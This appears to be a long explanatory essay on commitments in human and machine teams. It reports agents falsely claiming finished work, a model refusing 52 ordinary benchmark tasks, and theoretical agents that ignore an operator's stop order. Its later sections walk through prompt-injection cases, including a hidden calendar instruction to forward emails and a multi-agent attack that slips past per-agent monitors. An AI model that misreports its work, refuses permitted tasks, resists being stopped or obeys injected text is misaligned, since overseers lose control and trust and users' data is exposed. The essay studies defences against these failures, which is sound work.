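Some narrower claims are better supported. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people said which of three lines matched another in length after several actors all gave the same wrong answer. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, puts the human conformity rate at about 37%. The right answer was obvious, which suggests that people can go along with a group even when they have good evidence against it.

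A group can also agree on the wrong answer without any pressure. For example, three colleagues might have to choose between a northern and a southern route. All of them know the same three advantages of the northern route, but each knows a different two of the southern route's six. Each therefore compares three advantages with two and prefers the northern route, although together they know more advantages of the southern one.

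In what psychologists call a hidden profile, the information needed to find the right answer is divided among a group's members. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which groups in this situation spent much more time on information they all shared than on information only one member had. They were also less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

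Early agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. If two colleagues are just following the first one to vote, their votes add almost no evidence, just as repeated alarms from a drone add little when the same steady wind is pushing it off its route each time.

One remedy is to ask for judgements before the discussion starts. Another is to appoint a devil's advocate, and a machine might do that job without the fear of unpopularity that can inhibit a person. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes a language model that proposes an alternative when a consensus seems to be forming. The experiment assigned 138 three-person groups to a facilitator that addressed the whole group, private help for each member, or no help.

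People can carry out a group's decision even if they disagree with it. Someone who agrees to fly the northern route is committed to flying it, but she can still say she thinks it is the worse choice. The team needs to hear this because it may learn from her reasons which conditions should make it reconsider the decision.

### Commitments that lapse without notice

Suppose a colleague promises to watch the wind and call the drone's operator if it gets too strong. The operator hears nothing and assumes the wind is fine, but her colleague may have been called away. If the wind is too strong on 10% of days and he has stopped watching on 20%, independently of the wind, then about 2% of days without a call are dangerous. She may well treat the risk as zero, because his promise led her to expect no call in good weather.

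The lapse is hard to notice because the colleague's message is due only when something goes wrong. If he instead sends the wind speed every ten minutes, a missing message will show that he has stopped. This takes more of his time and hers, so it makes sense mainly for commitments whose lapse would be dangerous.

The National Research Council's *Complex Operational Decision Making in Networked Systems of Humans and Machines* (2014) gives a similar rule for teams in general. Members should report the status of their tasks and say when they are becoming overloaded or nearing the limit of what they do well. Colleagues can then step in, slow down or rely on someone else. The rule asks people to warn that they may soon fail to keep a commitment, which is more useful than apologising afterwards but harder to do.

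The National Research Council traces many failures of automated systems to poor communication about what the systems are doing. It gives the example of Asiana Airlines Flight 214, which crashed at San Francisco on July 6, 2013. The pilots expected the autothrottle to maintain the aircraft's speed, but it had stopped doing so after they changed other settings. The autothrottle worked as designed, but from the pilots' point of view it had dropped a task without clear enough notice.

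Lapsed commitments in human teams are hard to count because a lapse that does no harm usually leaves no record, whereas software agents leave complete records. In *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), pairs of language-model agents tried to add separate features to the same software, each working on its own copy and communicating by message. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded, succeeded about 25% of the time in pairs, roughly half the rate of a single agent doing both jobs.

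Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failed attempts by hand and attributed 32% of the failures to agents that didn't do what they had promised. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines of code and later reported that it had finished. Its partner relied on this, but the check was missing when the two copies were merged. In another 42% of the failures, an agent clearly described its work, but its partner carried on as if it hadn't.

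Pairs of agents that sent a plan in their first message had conflicting edits 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. More capable pairs may have been more likely to plan, so this doesn't prove that early planning reduced conflicts. Avoiding conflicts didn't ensure success, and pairs that could send messages did no better overall than pairs that couldn't. Khatua and colleagues suggest that when agents report that a task is done, they should include evidence a partner can check, such as the changed code itself. They found that improving the agents' prompts helped only slightly.

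### Do language models escalate?

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave Staw's task to o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. The table compares the average amounts, out of $20 million, that o4-mini and the people in Dhanda and colleagues' replication allocated to the division funded first.

| First decision and result | People | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Own choice, division recovered | $11.5 million | $14.4 million |
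| Own choice, division declined | $8.4 million | $4.7 million |
| Someone else's choice, division recovered | $9.0 million | $14.2 million |
| Someone else's choice, division declined | $7.0 million | $5.2 million |

The model followed the results more closely than people did, and gave slightly less to a failing division when it had made the first choice itself. Bose found a similar lack of escalation in gpt-oss-120B, an openly available OpenAI model. Mentioning an earlier investment changed its decisions by at most 1.9 percentage points, compared with about 35 in people. But the test was easy, because the scenario stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective.

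Both experiments gave the model a short summary of the situation. An agent partway through a long job has a record of everything it has tried, and this seems to matter more. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, asked agents to answer questions by searching small collections of invented documents. Before an agent started, they filled its history with either ten steps along a dead end or ten steps of irrelevant searching of about the same length. They then recorded whether it found the documents that led to the answer.

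Eight of the nine models switched to the useful documents less often after the dead end than after the irrelevant searching. For seven of them, the drop was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points, including 15 for Claude Opus 5 and 5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen3-Next dropped far more, from 87% after the irrelevant searching to 23.5% after the dead end. With no history, it switched every time.

Telling the agents that another assistant had done the earlier work made no detectable difference, so self-justification is a poor explanation. Agents seem to persist with failed work regardless of who did it. The histories were also artificial. In a smaller test, rigged search results led agents into dead ends of their own, and most of those later given an unrigged search did switch.

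Models differ in other tests of persistence. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as people to keep pursuing a goal after it had become less worthwhile, while other models ranged from extremely low to extremely high persistence. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), five of six models talked more about winning back their losses when they could choose their bet sizes.

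#### Roles and groups

Barkett and colleagues got very different results when they told o4-mini that it was a finance executive who had championed a failing division for over 20 years. The executive's stock options depended on the division, and the executive was getting divorced and had a child's college fees to pay. On average, the model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget. The model may have been playing the role well, since an executive with those stock options has a financial reason to keep the division going. The experiment also had no comparison group without the personal pressures, so it can't show which of them mattered.

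They also had two copies of the model discuss a failing investment over three rounds of messages. The pair escalated in 46.2% of trials when one was in charge and the other advised, and in 99.2% when they were equals. However, the published figures are inconsistent. The average share of money given to the consumer division is listed as 46.2% and 99.2% in the two settings, the same as the escalation rates, but as 48.7% overall. The two groups were almost equal in size, so the overall share should be about 73%. The finding needs to be replicated before anyone designs a team around it.

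Conformity in language models also depends heavily on the setting. Bose ran Asch's line test on gpt-oss-120B with scripted companions who gave the wrong answer. The model never conformed when the prompt presented the test as a routine task, but it conformed 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the Asch experiment, often giving the correct length before deferring to the group. Two Llama models hardly conformed in either case. A model may therefore reproduce a famous human weakness because it recognises what the experiment is supposed to show, which is a reason to be cautious about any test that closely copies a classic study.

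According to *Consilience*, hidden profiles don't depend on social pressure, and groups of language models have trouble with them too. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) suggests a related problem, that simulated groups agree more than the people they imitate. An organisation that rehearsed a decision with simulated staff could become overconfident in it.

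### What a mixed team could inherit

People can bring all four problems into a mixed team. The manager who bought the drones may keep paying for them after they have failed, and the operator may continue an inspection because the crew has already driven out. People's patience with robots that seem to be trying hard could make both problems worse.

Some machines can also introduce escalation. Simple route-following software doesn't take into account what the company has spent. But reading a long record of failed attempts may lead a language-model planner to continue them, and it seems unwise to give the planner a character with a personal stake in the plan. For a person, a fresh start means handing the decision to somebody else. Xiao and Yu's results suggest that a new agent would need to start without the old transcript, or with only its findings, though they didn't test this remedy.

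A drone can continue with a bad plan without any bias towards finishing it. On its way to a substation, it will fly into a storm if nobody has listed storms as a reason to stop. The remedy is to change the drone's instructions, whereas a pilot who already knows the weather limit needs help applying it.

People and machines can both produce false agreement. An operator may drop her objection because the planner sounds certain. Three copies of the same model may agree because they share the same mistake, and their votes are then no better evidence than those of colleagues who followed the first speaker. At least one opinion should come from a person or machine that hasn't seen the others' answers.

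Silent lapses can also start on either side, and shift changes are an obvious risk. The drone may still be committed to sending its next report to an operator who has gone home, while her replacement assumes that someone else is watching the wind. The replacement needs a list of what each team member is still committed to doing, and should see the drone's latest readings before hearing her predecessor's view of how the flight is going.

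## When should a machine drop a commitment, and whom must it tell?

A drone flying along a power line keeps receiving new information about the wind, other aircraft and the state of the line. It could recalculate its route after every update, or ignore all updates until it lands. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, describe the same choice in air traffic management, where their software was on trial at Sydney airport. Recalculating too often wastes time, while doing it too rarely can leave a system following a plan that no longer works.

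Under classical decision theory, a system would choose again whenever circumstances change, while an ordinary computer program runs to the end regardless. Rao and Georgeff take a middle course, in which the system reopens its plan only when a change is significant enough. Their approach is much like the filter and override in Bratman's design, and it assumes that the system can recognise such a change instantly.

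What counts as significant depends on the release condition, and agents that share a goal can behave very differently because their release conditions differ.

### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) defines three kinds of agent by when they stop intending something. The table slightly simplifies the paper's notation. In it, φ is what the agent intends to bring about, BEL means "believes" and GOAL means "has as a goal".

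| Agent | Keeps the intention until |
|---|---|
| Blindly committed | BEL(φ) |
| Single-minded | BEL(φ), or it no longer has BEL(φ is possible) |
| Open-minded | BEL(φ), or it no longer has GOAL(φ) |

Suppose the drone intends to photograph the insulators on pylon 30, but a storm has brought the pylon down. A blindly committed drone keeps looking for the pylon. A single-minded drone gives up once it no longer believes the picture is possible. An open-minded drone also gives up, because agents in this theory can only have goals they believe they can achieve.

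Now suppose the pylon is standing, but the power company has decided to replace the insulators anyway. Taking the picture is still possible, so a single-minded drone carries on. An open-minded drone stops if the company's decision changes the drone's goals.

Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded. They assume that no agent keeps an intention forever, and a blindly committed agent can drop an intention only when it believes it has succeeded. If a drone is blindly committed to photographing a pylon that is gone, it can satisfy the theorem only by wrongly concluding that it has taken the picture. The agent is sure to actually succeed only if its beliefs are also true.

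They also describe a mixed agent, which is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. It can change its goals, but it doesn't reconsider a method once it has chosen one. This seems a good starting point for the drone. The operator could send it to inspect another line, but while the northern line remained its target, it would keep to the filed route as long as that route was possible.

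### How often reconsidering pays

Researchers have tested these policies in Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores points by reaching or filling holes that appear and disappear. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified version to compare bold agents, which finish a plan before reconsidering it, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. They found that commitment can improve an agent's overall performance by saving computation.

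In 2001, Schut and Wooldridge repeated the comparison in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* and added an adaptive agent that decided for itself when to reconsider. They ran 25 trials, with each agent moving around a 20 × 20 grid for 15,000 time steps. They varied how fast the world changed and whether planning took zero, one, two or four time steps. Their main measure was effectiveness, the agent's score divided by the highest score it could have achieved.

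When planning took no time, the bold agent beat the cautious one in slowly changing worlds, but the cautious agent did better once the rate of change passed about 28 on a scale from 1 to 80. Taking four steps to plan hurt the cautious agent most, because it made a new plan after every move.

The adaptive agent divided the average distance to a square on the grid by the number of holes it estimated had appeared since it last deliberated. If its chosen hole was closer than the result, it kept going, and otherwise it reconsidered. For example, if the average distance is 10 steps and two holes have probably appeared, the threshold is 5, so an agent 3 steps from its hole carries on and one 8 steps away reconsiders.

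This agent beat both of the others at every rate of change when planning took no time. As planning took longer, its effectiveness fell close to the bold agent's, though it made far fewer moves. Surprisingly, it also reconsidered more often. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more holes can appear while the agent is planning. But their rule for Tileworld, unlike their general theory, doesn't subtract the time that planning takes, so the agent may have been reconsidering too often.

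In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack tested the kind of filter she had helped Bratman design, in which an agent's existing plans screen out conflicting options. She compared 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination. The most committed agent scored higher than the least committed one at every rate of change, though the difference was not statistically significant in the slowest and fastest worlds.

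Commitment helped most when the world changed at a moderate rate. In a slow world, few new options appear and the agent usually has time to consider them. As the pace increases, the time saved by ignoring options becomes more valuable, but so do the opportunities the agent misses. In the fastest world, both agents scored so badly that commitment made little difference. The cautious agent did better in Schut and Wooldridge's fast worlds when planning took no time. In Pollack's experiments thinking took time, which probably explains why commitment never hurt there.

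All these agents worked alone, so nobody else lost anything when they changed their plans. Suppose a new route would save the drone six minutes but make six people on the repair crews wait five minutes each. The crews would lose 30 minutes of work in total to save the drone six minutes of flying. A drone that counts only its own time will therefore change its plan too often, and the Tileworld scores probably understate the value of commitment in a team.

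Schut and Wooldridge gave their adaptive agent the rate at which holes appeared and planned to have later agents learn it. Other researchers have since treated the whole choice between acting and thinking as something an agent can learn from its surroundings. Even so, *Revising Beliefs and Intentions in Stochastic Environments* notes that revising intentions has received less research attention than revising beliefs. A learned rule would also give the operator a new problem, since she would need to know roughly when the drone was likely to drop a commitment.

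### What partners owe each other

An agent working alone can drop a plan without telling anyone. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) uses a convoy of two drivers to explain why a partner can't. Driver A leads the way until driver B knows how to get home, and each intends to do his part as long as the other does.

These separate intentions aren't enough to keep the convoy together. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he can no longer intend to lead B there, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding away. The convoy can also fail when neither driver has given up. B might pull over because his car has broken down, and A might take this to mean that B knows the way and drive on.

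Levesque and colleagues therefore define a joint persistent goal, written JPG(x, y, p, q). Agents x and y have p as a joint persistent goal if three conditions hold:

- They mutually believe that p isn't true yet.
- They mutually believe that both want p to become true.
- They mutually believe that each holds p as a "weak goal", and this lasts until they mutually believe that p is true, that p is impossible or that q is false.

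The team has a goal p and a reason q for pursuing it, so the goal becomes irrelevant if q is false. A member with a weak goal is either still pursuing p or has privately learned that p is true or impossible and wants to make this mutually known. In the version that the computer scientist Milind Tambe later used, a member who learns that the goal has become irrelevant must also make that mutually known.

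The definition includes the word "weak" because a driver who discovers that p is impossible has to give it up immediately, before he has had time to tell anyone. A simpler definition, requiring both drivers to keep wanting p until they mutually believed it was achieved or impossible, would therefore contradict itself. Releasing both drivers as soon as their mutual belief lapsed wouldn't work either, because any doubt about the other driver would then end the convoy.

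Under this definition, a member who learns that the goal is achieved or impossible becomes committed to making sure that the others know. No member may quit just because it suspects that its partner has, since few joint projects would survive if everyone did so. Carrying on can waste some effort, but the partner is committed to telling the member if the work has become pointless.

Levesque and colleagues use the same idea to explain why contracts usually specify something concrete to deliver. A party must do what the contract requires, and the other party must be able to see that it has been done.

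The theory assumes that team members can always reach the mutual belief they need. Singh's objection about unreliable messages applies here, so a practical system has to settle for something weaker than mutual belief, such as an acknowledgement.

### A drone finds its route blocked

Suppose the drone and its operator have a joint persistent goal to photograph the whole northern line this afternoon. Their reason, q, is that the power company needs the pictures before a storm arrives tomorrow. At pylon 22, the drone finds a crane across its route.

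The drone first has to work out whether the goal is still possible. If it can go around the crane and finish, it keeps the goal and changes only the route. It must still tell the operator about the change, because she has planned her crews' work around the original route. But if the detour would use too much battery, the drone now believes that it can't photograph the whole line.

At that moment the drone stops pursuing the goal, but the operator doesn't know yet. She is still keeping a crew away from pylon 30 so that the drone can pass. The drone therefore has to tell her that it can't finish, and should also report where the crane is and which pylons it has photographed. If she doesn't acknowledge the message, the drone sends it again. Once she acknowledges it, they can both drop the goal, and she can send the crew up pylon 30.

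The theory doesn't specify where the drone should wait for her reply. A drone that is low on battery can't hover for long, so its designers need to give it a default, such as flying back to a landing site on the part of the route it has already cleared. The drone should include this default in its message.

The theory also doesn't require the drone to tell people outside the team. The crew at pylon 30 may have planned their day around the flight without agreeing to anything with the drone. If the operator counts as the only other member, someone has to make it her job to pass the news on. Everyone whose plans depend on the commitment should be told, whether or not they are formally part of the team. Announcing changes also makes unannounced ones more suspicious, as an earlier example showed.

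A machine must also tell its team when it has fulfilled a commitment. If the drone finishes early and doesn't report it, the crew may spend an hour waiting for it after it has landed.

### How STEAM put the duty into practice

Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* implemented the joint persistent goal in software called STEAM. Until then, his simulated helicopter pilots had relied on special instructions for each situation, which couldn't cover everything. In one run, the commander finished fighting and flew home without its company. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report.

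STEAM gives every pilot the same general rules for teamwork. Before starting a team task, the leader broadcasts a request and each member confirms, so nobody starts alone. A pilot can end the task only by updating the team's shared beliefs, usually by sending a message. For instance, a pilot who sees an enemy tank on the route tells the others to abandon the flight plan and gives the tank's position and direction so they can avoid it.

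The software also records how the team's task depends on each member. Scouting a position needs a scout and a group waiting behind, so losing the only scout makes the task impossible. The team then looks for a replacement whose existing duties aren't critical. If it finds none, the whole company goes home. This addressed the crashed scout, and STEAM's rules also addressed the other eight failures Tambe listed.

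#### Deciding when a message is worth sending

Telling everyone everything would overload the radio, and in a war it could reveal the team's position. STEAM therefore compares the cost of a message with the harm it might prevent. A pilot who learns that a task has ended sends a message if

τ × C_mt > C_c

where τ is the probability that the others don't already know, C_mt is the harm done if they fail to coordinate, and C_c is the cost of the message. This follows from comparing the two choices. If ending the task properly is worth B to the team, sending the message gives B − C_c, and staying silent gives B − τC_mt on average.

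Suppose there is a 50% chance that the operator doesn't know about the crane, and that a misunderstanding would waste 60 minutes of a crew's time. If the machine says nothing, the crew loses 30 minutes on average, so a message that takes a minute to read is worth sending.

The drone may also be unsure whether the crane really blocks the route. Let δ be the probability that it does, and C_n the nuisance of calling off the inspection for nothing. The drone should then announce that the inspection is over only if

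δ × τ × C_mt > C_c + (1 − δ) × C_n

If δ is 30% and a false announcement would waste 20 minutes, the left side is 9 minutes and the right side is 15, so the drone shouldn't announce that the inspection is over. STEAM has another kind of message for this situation, which warns of a threat to the goal without ending it. The drone could report a possible obstruction and then fly closer to look. (The numbers are illustrative, and Tambe's software used only rough values such as "low" and "high".)

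Tambe compared three versions of the team. Balanced pilots used the cost rule, cautious pilots always sent a message, and reckless pilots sent one only when the possible harm was high.

| Team | Messages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Few, adjusted to the conditions | Completed the attack mission in all six conditions tested |
| Cautious | 10 to 20 times as many as the balanced team, or more | Also completed it, but larger teams couldn't run in real time |
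| Reckless | Very few | Failed the attack mission, even in normal conditions |

The balanced team sent fewer messages when the penalty for communicating rose and more when visibility was poor. With the computing power available, the cautious team couldn't keep up in real time with more than six or seven pilots. In a separate transport mission, the reckless team succeeded with only one or two messages, but it acted inappropriately when Tambe made the transport helicopters arrive late, while the balanced team still coped.

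STEAM ran in about ten simulated military exercises, and its 283 rules worked unchanged in both helicopter missions. Only 110 of them were useful for a simulated soccer team, whose players often couldn't tell when a teammate had failed.

#### What silence means

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of what teammates know. STEAM assumes that pilots in the same place can all see the same things, so it treats visible events as common knowledge. That would be a bad assumption for a drone and an operator at a desk. It may be risky even for a crew standing under the line, because busy people can miss something in plain view.

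Selective communication also makes silence harder to interpret. If the drone sends nothing, there may be nothing to report, or the drone may have wrongly decided that the operator already knew. For changes that could put people in danger, it seems safer to require a message every time and use the cost rule for the rest.

### When the operator says stop

Suppose the drone is flying normally and the operator tells it to stop because she has heard that a film crew is working under the line. None of the basic release conditions applies, because the drone hasn't finished inspecting the line, it still could, and the storm that prompted the inspection is still coming.

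In Singh's account, the operator is the creditor and can release the drone whenever she likes. But under a joint persistent goal, she and the drone are equal partners, and neither can release the other just by changing their mind. Levesque and colleagues also expect partners to avoid making the joint action impossible. If the drone obeyed the order to land now, it could not finish this afternoon, so it would be acting against the goal.

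Levesque and colleagues were explaining what it is to act together, not designing controls for aircraft, so their theory doesn't imply that a drone built on it would resist its operator. But software that followed their definition literally, with nothing added, would have no reason to stop, and the more firmly it held the goal, the less directable it would be.

Changing the type of agent only partly helps. Blind and single-minded drones would carry on, because the line can still be inspected. An open-minded drone would stop if the order removed the inspection from its goals. But Rao and Georgeff say an agent has no direct control over its desires, so the designers would have to make the drone's goals depend on the operator's orders.

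STEAM comes closer to what the operator needs because it has a leader. Members who disagree about the next task adopt the leader's choice. However, a task already under way ends only when one of its listed conditions holds, so an order to stop works only if it is one of them.

Adding an order to the list of release conditions needn't be difficult. When military experts wanted the helicopters to avoid enemy vehicles instead of flying over them, Tambe added one condition for abandoning the flight plan. STEAM then coordinated the change, although the evasive manoeuvres needed separate programming. The greater danger is that nobody thinks to add the order, because the basic list can look complete without it.

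Levesque and colleagues mention in a note that goals could also be ranked, letting an agent drop one that conflicts with a more important goal. Obeying a stop order could then rank above finishing any inspection. This works as long as the drone recognises the conflict, and someone still has to decide what ranks above the stop order.

### Three ways to keep the operator in charge

#### Making every commitment conditional on approval

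The reason q can include the operator's approval. The drone then commits to inspecting the line as long as the power company needs the pictures and the operator still approves. If she withdraws her approval, the goal becomes irrelevant, and the drone acknowledges the order and stops.

Everyone else who relies on the drone bears part of the burden. The crew at pylon 30 now has to predict the operator as well as the drone. An attacker who can imitate her can also cancel any flight, so the drone has to check who sent the order.

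Designers must also decide whether the operator's approval lasts until she withdraws it or has to be renewed. A drone that assumes approval continues will miss an order to stop if it loses its radio link, but requiring renewal means a lost signal can stop a flight that nobody wanted to stop. Suppose the operator's console sends a renewal every minute and 1% of these signals are lost at random. Over a 30-minute flight, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Waiting for three missed signals in a row would make accidental stops very rare if losses were random, but real losses tend to come together, for example when the drone flies behind a hill. The drone could also fly on for about three minutes after losing contact.

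#### Setting an expiry time

Levesque and colleagues note that q can also contain an expiry date. The drone might commit to the inspection for ten minutes at a time, after which it needs a new commitment to continue. If its radio link broke, it could still stop on time because it needs only a clock to do so.

An expiry time on its own is a slow way to stop a machine. If a drone's commitment lasts ten minutes and the operator changes her mind at a random moment, the drone will continue for another five minutes on average, flying 3 km at 10 metres per second. Shorter terms reduce the delay but require more renewals, and the crew can't rely on the drone's plans beyond the current term.

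The commitment might also expire while the drone is between two live wires. The drone can then give up the inspection, but it still has to fly out safely. The requirement to avoid the wires and the people below shouldn't expire.

#### Requiring approval for each change

The operator could instead require the drone to keep to its plan unless she approves a change. This makes the drone most predictable for the crew, because nothing changes without a person knowing. She would still need a separate command to stop the flight, since the rule only limits changes that the drone proposes.

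Asking a human supervisor to approve every change takes up her time. If she supervises 20 drones and each proposes a change every ten minutes, she gets a request every 30 seconds on average. She may start approving them without reading them, and her approval would then add delay but very little safety. Letting the drones make small changes on their own would help, as Shively and colleagues suggested for aircraft.

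The problem is more serious when there is no time to ask. Suppose a rescue helicopter comes round a hill 500 metres ahead of the drone, and the two are closing at 50 metres per second, so they will meet in ten seconds. If the operator needs 15 seconds to read and answer a request, a drone that waits for permission will still be on its filed route when the helicopter reaches it. A locked boundary in the flight software could be just as dangerous if the drone had to cross that boundary to avoid the helicopter.

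The drone therefore needs advance permission for a few emergency actions. For example, it might be allowed to brake, descend or turn away whenever it detects an aircraft within a set distance. It would tell the operator at the same time and wait for her approval before resuming the route.

This exception also has drawbacks. A faulty sensor could make the drone dodge aircraft that aren't there, and an attacker could use a false emergency as an excuse to take it off its route. A narrow exception is easier to check, but it won't cover an emergency that nobody foresaw, such as a fire under the line. Permission to do "anything necessary for safety" would cover the fire, but it would also make almost any deviation defensible. It seems best to limit what the drone may do in an emergency, not which emergencies count, so that it can avoid any danger but can't use the exception to fly somewhere new.

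#### Combining them

| Repair | The operator orders a stop | The radio link fails | A helicopter approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional on approval | The drone stops when the order arrives | It stops or continues, depending on what silence means | It needs an emergency exception to leave its route |
| Expiry time | It may continue until the time runs out | It stops when the time runs out | It needs an emergency exception to leave its route |
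| Approval for each change | She needs a separate stop command | It keeps to the plan | It waits for permission unless it has an exception |

The repairs cover different failures, so a drone could reasonably use all of them. The operator's order would end the inspection immediately, and an expiry time would end it if the order couldn't get through. The drone would need approval for changes that affect the crews, but not for a short list of emergency actions. How long the terms should be and which changes need approval are practical questions outside the theory. Tambe's experiments don't cover them either, because they measured coordination among software pilots and didn't test a person trying to stop a mission.

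The team must also agree on what "stop" means. Cutting the motors would drop the drone on the film crew, and hovering would be dangerous if a helicopter were approaching. A stop order should end the inspection at once and send the drone to a safe place to land. The drone should still be able to take the emergency actions on the way.

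## Can language-model agents be held to their plans?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model decides what to do next and uses tools, such as an email account or a web browser, to do it. Many of these agents write a plan before they start. But the plan is only text that the model reads along with everything else during the job, so a later email or web page can change what the agent does.

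A model that tells the user its plan can still act differently. A separate program can enforce the plan by running only the actions in it, provided the model can't override that program.

Enforcement matters because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. Models can't always tell these instructions from the user's. Training makes them better at it but doesn't guarantee that they will succeed.

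### One email, step by step

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called plan-then-execute, in which the agent fixes its list of actions before it reads anything an outsider could have written. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, John. Suppose the user is the drone's operator, and an attacker has sent her a calendar invitation with a hidden instruction to forward her recent emails to an outside address.

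1. The model reads only the operator's request. It plans two actions, which are to read today's calendar and to send an email to John, and leaves the text of the email blank.
2. The software accepts the plan and makes every other action unavailable.
3. The software fetches the day's events, including the attacker's invitation.
4. The model writes the email from these events, and so reads the hidden instruction for the first time.
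5. The software sends the email to John and stops.

At step 4 the model may well try to obey the attacker. It can't forward the operator's emails, because the plan has no action for that, but it can change what it writes to John. If John uses the schedule to send out crews, a false flight time could put someone on pylon 30 when the drone arrives.

The plan fixes which actions the agent takes and in what order, but not all the data those actions use. Some requests even leave the recipients open. If the operator asks the assistant to tell her regular collaborators that she will be on holiday, it has to work out who they are from her emails and calendar, and an attacker may be able to add a name. Some actions are also too broad to be safe. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an assistant limited to finding and moving files could still move confidential ones to a public drive. If the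 operator pastes an attacker's text into her own request, the attacker can influence the plan itself.

### Keeping track of where information came from

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea further. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it divides the work between two models. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model processes untrusted material, such as the calendar, but can't use any tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each piece of information came from, and can check this against security policies before every tool call.

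For the operator's email, the program would fetch the calendar, have the quarantined model turn the events into a readable schedule, and send it to John, without passing the invitation to the privileged model.

The policies matter most when the agent has to look something up. If an attacker has altered John's address in an old message, a plain list of actions would let the agent send the schedule to the attacker. Under CaMeL, a policy can stop private information from going to anyone who lacks permission to read it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient as an example of what this check can block.

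| What the attacker tries | Fixed list of actions | CaMeL with a suitable policy |
|---|---|---|
| Send a second email to an outsider | Blocked | Blocked |
| Alter an address that the agent looks up | Not blocked | Blocked |
| Alter the schedule that John receives | Not blocked | Not blocked |

Someone has to write the policies, and a policy about who may read a schedule doesn't check whether the schedule is true.

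### What early planning costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on teams of agents, using an extended version of AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and travel tasks. One agent received the user's request and gave parts of it to specialists, such as email and calendar agents. The researchers used no security policies, so the results show only the effect of fixing the plan. The table gives the share of 949 attacks that succeeded against each model, and the share of 97 ordinary tasks each model completed without an attack.

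| Model | Attacks succeeding without CaMeL | Attacks succeeding with CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |

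Fable 5's task figures are low partly because it refused 52 of the ordinary tasks, perhaps because the setting looked like a security test. On the other 45, its success rate fell from 91.1% to 84.4%.

For GPT-4.1, the plan blocked nearly every attack but halved the number of tasks completed. For GPT-5.5, it reduced task completion by 13 percentage points and did not measurably improve security, since none of the attacks had worked without it. The plan could still help protect newer models, because the benchmark's attacks may be too weak to test them. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which people found attacks that worked on every frontier model tested. A fixed plan also blocks attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided they depend on adding an action. Whether this protection justifies the 13-point drop depends on how much damage the agent could do.

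Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent had committed to a plan before seeing the data. Suppose an agent plans to read a report and email a summary, but the report refers to a second file that the agent also needs. An ordinary agent would open that file, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allowed for this. Bratman's agent design had an override for such surprises, but here an override would also let an attacker change the plan, because the surprise arrives in untrusted material. The stronger models generally lost fewer tasks, perhaps because they are better at foreseeing what a task will need.

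### A team can go wrong while every member follows its plan

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found an attack that works even when every agent uses CaMeL. They asked a team of three agents to summarise job applicants' details and send the summary to Julie on Slack, a workplace messaging service. A database agent fetched the details, a coordinating agent had them summarised, and a notification agent sent the message. The attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outsider.

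The database agent and the coordinator treated the planted text as data, and neither changed its plan. But the coordinator pasted the summary, with the attacker's instruction still in it, into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated that request as coming from its user. It wrote a plan with two actions, a Slack message to Julie and an email to the outsider, and carried out both.

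All three agents did exactly what they had planned, so a monitor that compared each agent with its own plan would have found no deviation. Comparing the team's combined actions with the user's request would easily have revealed the problem, because she had asked for one Slack message and no emails.

The researchers fixed this by giving agents two separate channels. One carries instructions, and the software blocks anything derived from a tool's output from entering it. The other carries data, which the receiving agent can use without its planning model reading it. No attack in the benchmark then succeeded, but GPT-5.5's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell further, from 73.2% to 66.0%, and GPT-4.1's fell from 38.1% to 24.7%.

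### Planning for a screen that nobody has seen yet

Planning ahead is even harder for an agent that clicks and types on an ordinary computer. An email tool always does the same kind of thing, but a click might close a window or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a complete plan with branches for situations that might come up. For instance, the plan might include a check for whether a cookie notice is covering the page, and a step to close it if so. A second model looks at the screen and answers the questions in the plan, but can't add steps.

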